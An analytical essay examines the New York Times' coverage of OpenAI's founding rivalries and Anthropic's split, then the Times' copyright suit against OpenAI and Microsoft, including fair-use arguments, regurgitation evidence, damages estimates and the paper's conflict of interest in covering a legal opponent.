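Dario Amodei, who had been at the Rosewood dinner, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. The Times reported that he disliked the Microsoft deal because it was making OpenAI too commercial, and that he and some colleagues tried to get the board to "push Mr. Altman out". When this failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists founded Anthropic.

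The Times reported that Anthropic's co-founders had tried to remove Altman, citing three people on 21 November and five on 3 December. All were anonymous, and "familiar with the matter" can describe either a participant or someone who heard about it later. Anthropic's spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, denied the allegation on the record. She said there had been "no attempt to remove Sam Altman" by the co-founders, who had decided for themselves to leave and negotiated their exit over several weeks. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the shortened version that ran in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, included the allegation but omitted the denial.

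Both sides may be describing the same conversations. The researchers may have thought they were raising a concern when they told directors that the chief executive was taking the lab in the wrong direction, while his friends saw a coup. Aldous did not deny that the group complained to the board, so it probably did. Whether it asked for Altman's removal is still in dispute.

In any case, the departure closely fits the pattern the Times describes. People who feared commercial pressure left to start a competitor, which two years later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. By then Google was funding both DeepMind and an offshoot of the lab that Altman and Musk had set up to beat it.

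### What rivalry explains

The article's last long episode takes place at Bill Gates's house near Seattle. Gates had told Altman and Brockman that he would doubt large language models could work until one did something that required critical thinking, such as passing an advanced high school biology exam. On 24 August 2022 they came back with GPT-4 and Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher who had won a medal in an international biology olympiad. Brockman gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions and Voss graded the answers, only one of which was wrong. Brockman said that the model's ability to converse "kind of fell out, almost magically".

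Ego and fear cannot explain that score. They explain who founded the labs and why rich men funded them, but a race also needs a technology that keeps improving. The companies that bid for Hinton's group in 2012 had seen that neural networks worked, and nothing in the Times's account suggests that fear of extinction brought Microsoft or Baidu to the auction. Musk's complaint acknowledges that the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its language models, came from Google. There would very likely have been a race without Musk, Altman or Amodei, though they probably made it faster and certainly added competitors.

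The Times calls it a "brain-stretching paradox" that the people most worried about AI were among the most determined to build it, and says they believe "that they alone can keep A.I. from endangering Earth". Suleyman told its reporters that he saw no contradiction, since the aim was to reduce the dangers and keep the benefits. Altman made a more modest claim in his email of May 2015. To justify building AI himself, he needed to believe only that somebody would build it anyway and that Google would be worse. This reasoning is consistent for one person, but when several people follow it, every new lab gives the others one more rival to fear and makes it harder for any of them to wait.

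OpenAI's founders received a related warning in January 2016, when a correspondent whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that giving the technology away was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and that openness was good for recruiting for the time being. He did not discuss whether there should be another lab.

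### The rest of the series

The newsletter by Weise and Metz also covers the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had called it a "low key research preview" internally and did not foresee its success. That success set Google and Meta racing to release their own products. A Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that worrying about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". The email is in some ways better evidence of a race than the birthday party, because the executive was describing his own priorities as he set them.

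Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang wrote the article on regulation, *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms*. Their main example was the European Union, whose regulators proposed "future proof" rules in 2021 that did not anticipate the advances behind ChatGPT, released a year and a half later.

Critics objected that *Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement*, a short guide to the characters, named twelve men and no women. In its defense, the guide accompanied a story about founders and investors, nearly all of whom were men. But its title referred to the people behind modern AI, and its summary line mentioned researchers first. Fei-Fei Li had a strong claim to be included, because she led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs on which Hinton and his students trained the 2012 network that made their company valuable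 at auction.

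## The copyright suit and the Times's two roles

When OpenAI's board fired Altman, the New York Times Company had been in contact with OpenAI and Microsoft for about seven months. It had approached them in April 2023 to object to the use of its articles and seek a deal that included commercial terms and technical limits on what their products could do with Times work. The talks failed, and on 27 December the company sued both in federal court in Manhattan.

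### Copying to train and copying to answer

In its complaint, the Times alleges that OpenAI copied its articles to train models and that OpenAI's chatbots then reproduced some of those articles in their answers. A court could allow one kind of copying and forbid the other.

The evidence on training comes mostly from what OpenAI had published about GPT-3. One of its datasets, WebText2, consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It held less than 4 percent of the text, but OpenAI gave it 22 percent of the weight in training. Training therefore went through WebText2 about 2.9 times, but through less than half of Common Crawl, a far larger copy of the web. Times pages made up 1.23 percent of the sources in an open re-creation of WebText2. If they were of ordinary length, they supplied roughly 0.27 percent of GPT-3's training (1.23 percent of 22 percent), which is a lot for one publisher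 and doesn't include the Times articles in Common Crawl.

A chatbot's answer can draw on an article in two ways. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can reproduce it in full, which is called regurgitation. A chatbot connected to a search engine can also fetch an article, add its text to the user's question and have the model write an answer from both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it works even if the model never trained on the article.

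The Times gave examples of both. GPT-4 reproduced, almost word for word, several paragraphs of an 18-month, 600-interview investigation into New York taxi loans. A ChatGPT user who complained of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a 2012 article about an avalanche, received its opening paragraphs. Another user asked for the start of Pete Wells's review of a Guy Fieri restaurant and then kept asking for the next sentence. ChatGPT supplied real sentences from the review but in the wrong order, so it copied the review without providing a good substitute for it.

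Using retrieval, Bing reproduced recommendations from Wirecutter, the Times's product review site, without the links that earn Wirecutter a commission. Bing Chat also attributed to the Times a list of 15 heart-healthy foods, including red wine. The article it cited had no such list and did not mention 12 of the foods.

Four of the seven claims are for copyright infringement. The Times accuses all the defendants of direct infringement, and Microsoft and several OpenAI companies of vicarious infringement, which means profiting from copying that they could control. It also brings two claims of contributory infringement, one against Microsoft for supplying the computers and one against all the defendants for helping users infringe. The other three claims are for unfair competition, for damaging the Times's trademarks with false attributions, and for removing copyright notices and similar information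 in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

The Times did not name an exact sum but wrote that the defendants owed "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". It also asked for a permanent injunction and the destruction of all models and training sets that incorporate its work.

The Times's lawyers also used an interview from the board crisis to show how deeply Microsoft was involved in OpenAI's work. They quoted two long passages from *Satya Nadella on Hiring the Most Powerful Man in AI* (2023), which Intelligencer published on 21 November, four days after Altman's firing. Nadella said Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The lawyers presented this as an acknowledgment of Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI's operations "and, therefore, its copyright infringement".

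Nadella was reassuring customers, and he did not discuss copyright in the published transcript. In On With Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (2023), he also said that OpenAI's board had not consulted him and that Microsoft had no relationship with the board, which does not suggest that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The passages came from a podcast, not from the Times's own reporting on the crisis.

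### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI (2024) answered the suit on 8 January in the post *OpenAI and journalism*. It argued that training on publicly available material is fair use, and said it let publishers opt out anyway, as the Times had done in August 2023. It called regurgitation "a rare bug" and said it was more common when the same text appears on many websites. OpenAI thought the Times had manipulated its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts, and had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts.

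The complaint only partly supports this. The requests for "Snow Fall" and the Fieri review were short, and a reader without a subscription might well type them. But for the taxi investigation, the lawyers printed GPT-4's output beside the article and left out the prompt, describing it only as "minimal".

The two companies also give different accounts of how the talks ended. OpenAI wrote that they were about a partnership to display Times reporting in ChatGPT with attribution, and had seemed to be going well up to the last communication on 19 December. It said it learned of the suit by reading the Times. But footnotes in the complaint show that the lawyers were checking websites on 21 December, and a 69-page complaint would probably take longer to write than the eight days between the last communication and the filing. The Times was very probably preparing to sue while it negotiated, which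 is common in commercial disputes.

OpenAI added that the Times had mentioned regurgitation but repeatedly refused to share examples. The Times says it told the companies that their tools infringed its copyrights, which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

### The four factors

Fair use allows some copying without a licence, and the defendant has to prove that its copying qualifies. Judges weigh four factors, and the outcome of the suit depends mainly on how those factors apply to training A.I. models.

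Courts weighing fair use look first at the purpose of the copying. OpenAI argues that training is "transformative" because a model analyses articles for patterns instead of republishing them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page the company keeps updating, cites two June 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which California judges found training on books highly transformative and fair. The rulings were narrower than OpenAI suggests. The judge in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the judge in *Kadrey* stressed that the authors had argued their case badly. Neither ruling binds the New York court hearing the Times's suit.

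The news publishers answer that a chatbot delivers news to readers, as a newspaper does. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they also rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, under which copying for much the same purpose as the original requires a particular justification. They say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalize.

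OpenAI had made a similar point in January 2024, when it wrote that Times content "didn't meaningfully contribute" to training its existing models. That helped explain why OpenAI would not pay much for the articles, but it also makes it harder to explain why the company had to take them. Its best answer is probably that a model can do without any one newspaper, but could not be trained if every source were withheld.

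The next fair use factor is the nature of the work. Copyright does not cover facts, and courts protect factual writing less strongly than fiction. This helps OpenAI a little, but the Times is suing over the wording of its articles, not the facts in them.

The amount copied looks worse for OpenAI, which took whole articles. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the news organizations' argument that the technology companies want a world where they can do this freely. But in the Google Books case of 2015, the federal appeals court for New York accepted the copying of entire books because Google showed the public only snippets. So even the argument about training depends partly on how often ChatGPT shows users whole passages.

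The last factor is the effect on the market. The Times says that readers who can get its work from a chatbot will not subscribe, and that it has lost licence fees AI companies should have paid. OpenAI had signed licensing deals with The Associated Press in July 2023 and with the publisher Axel Springer that December, so a market for licences clearly existed. OpenAI maintains that its models neither replace the articles nor harm their market. The licensing argument is partly circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the law requires one.

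Some copyright owners argue more broadly that AI will flood the market with competing text, even when that text copies nobody's words. The judge in *Kadrey* took this "market dilution" theory seriously, but several outside briefs in the OpenAI case attack it.

### The case up to December 2026

OpenAI moved to dismiss in February 2024. On 4 April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims but let the case, which centers on fair use, go ahead. The same month, the courts combined about a dozen similar cases before him. The other news plaintiffs include the Daily News, The Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis.

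The two sides then fought over access to ChatGPT users' conversations. According to OpenAI, the Times demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025, a number later reduced to 20 million, to look for people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI called this an invasion of privacy. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, lost, and handed them over with personal details removed.

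OpenAI's best statistic seems to have come from the conversations. In a brief of 23 October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, the 1.4 billion chats that the Times first wanted would contain about 1,700 instances. OpenAI added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates.

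The figure is good evidence that few people used ChatGPT to read articles word for word. It is weaker evidence about close paraphrases, and OpenAI had been making its models more resistant to regurgitation since the suit began. The publishers filed their main brief the same day as OpenAI, so it was not a reply to OpenAI's. They focus instead on the copying of whole articles for training and retrieval, and they argue that the defendants must show there was no market harm.

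OpenAI's page also lists a 6 August 2026 order dismissing more of the Times's claims, but does not specify which ones. In September the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI filed its papers on 4 September, and Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* describes a matching motion from Microsoft. The news publishers' motion covers only training. In October the publishers withdrew a key study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it.

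A ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, gives the publishers some support. The court ruled against a legal research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. OpenAI says the ruling does not apply to it.

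The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft. It told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

On 6 November Stein admitted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The plaintiffs' backers included ProPublica, PEN America and the Association of American Publishers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the Authors Alliance backed the defendants.

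The Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither side, may be the most useful of the briefs. As summarized in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), it argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. This fits the evidence better than either side's full position. ChatGPT puts a fetched article directly into an answer about the same news, while the case against training has to rely more on lost licence fees and on competition from text that copies nothing.

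Stein had not ruled on fair use by 5 December 2026. The day before, the federal appeals court in New York revived a separate suit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story (2026), which accuses the company of removing copyright information. A lower court had dismissed the suit because it saw no specific harm. The appeals court's decision may help publishers with similar DMCA claims, but it does not concern fair use.

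### How the damages could reach billions

A copyright owner can ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of a financial loss. The Copyright Act sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work, and at up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The news plaintiffs together assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. At the minimum, that comes to

10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion.

Most of this is based on the Times's own archive. The Times claimed over 3 million registered works in 2023 and over 10 million in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026).

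The publishers are unlikely to collect close to the full amount. If training was fair use, they can recover only for other copying, such as articles reproduced in answers. They also have to show that the defendants copied each work, and they generally cannot claim statutory damages for a work if the infringement began before they registered the work. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles.

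It also disputes that each article counts as a separate work. The Act treats all parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue may be a compilation. The Times says it has registered its print edition every day for over 100 years. A century of daily issues is about 36,500 works, which would come to roughly $27 million at $750 each. If the archive counted as 10 million separate works, the total would be at least $7.5 billion.

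### Reporting on an opponent

The Times Company had a financial interest in OpenAI throughout the time its newsroom was covering the crisis. It was discussing a partnership with OpenAI until 19 December and sued for damages eight days later. A newspaper might go easy on OpenAI if it wanted a deal, or be harsh if it was about to sue.

Readers learned of the talks at the latest on 27 December, when Grynbaum and Mac (2023) reported the suit in the Times. Licensed reprints of the crisis articles cannot show whether the paper disclosed the talks earlier, because newspapers often shorten what they reprint. If it did not, it should have, because a reader weighing an article about whether Altman could be trusted would want to know that the publisher was negotiating with his company, even if the reporters were not involved. The Times may have needed to keep some details confidential, but it could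 have disclosed the talks in a sentence without giving their terms.

The Times's report of the suit was mostly fair. Grynbaum and Mac quoted OpenAI's statement that its conversations with the Times had been "moving forward constructively", and a venture capital firm's warning that copyright liability could kill AI companies or badly slow them down. But they did not mention fair use, which was already the defendants' public position and had been discussed in the Times's own complaint. The article included a note that Times journalists may not have a direct financial stake in companies they cover. That rule is sensible, but it did not address this conflict, because the stake was their employer's.

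Since the suit, Times articles about OpenAI have carried a disclosure in parentheses. OpenAI accuses the paper of turning its coverage into "a platform for its legal arguments" by putting these notes in the middle of stories. The charge is weak, because a disclosure has to describe the dispute and more people will see it in the middle of a story than at the end. The wording has also become fairer. In the August 2024 note that OpenAI quotes, the Times said it had sued "for copyright infringement" and included no denial. In the notes from November and December 2025, it said it was "claiming" infringement and that the companies denied it.

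OpenAI could have made a better complaint about the December 2025 example. The quoted passage is about how OpenAI protects users' private information, but the note mentions only copyright. The Times was in court at the time seeking 20 million of those users' conversations, and readers of that passage needed to know this more than they needed to know about the copyright claim.

OpenAI also says the Times barely covered the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings, both of which went largely against copyright owners. That would be a more serious fault than a badly placed note, because readers cannot notice a story the newspaper does not run. But OpenAI's only evidence is a list of other outlets that reported the rulings.

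Newspapers usually deal with such conflicts by separating the newsroom from the business, so that reporters do not decide whom the company sues and its executives and lawyers do not edit the news. Otherwise the Times would have to stop covering one of the most important companies in the world, or give up its legal claims against any company it covers. But outsiders cannot easily check that the separation holds, and the Times's description of its independence in the complaint is part of its case.

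No public evidence shows that the talks or the suit shaped the Times's coverage of the crisis. OpenAI has had nearly three years of litigation to look for such evidence, and it does not claim on its page about the suit that any article on the firing was slanted. The later testimony also does not suggest that the Times campaigned against Altman, since Sutskever's memo criticized him more harshly than the Times had.
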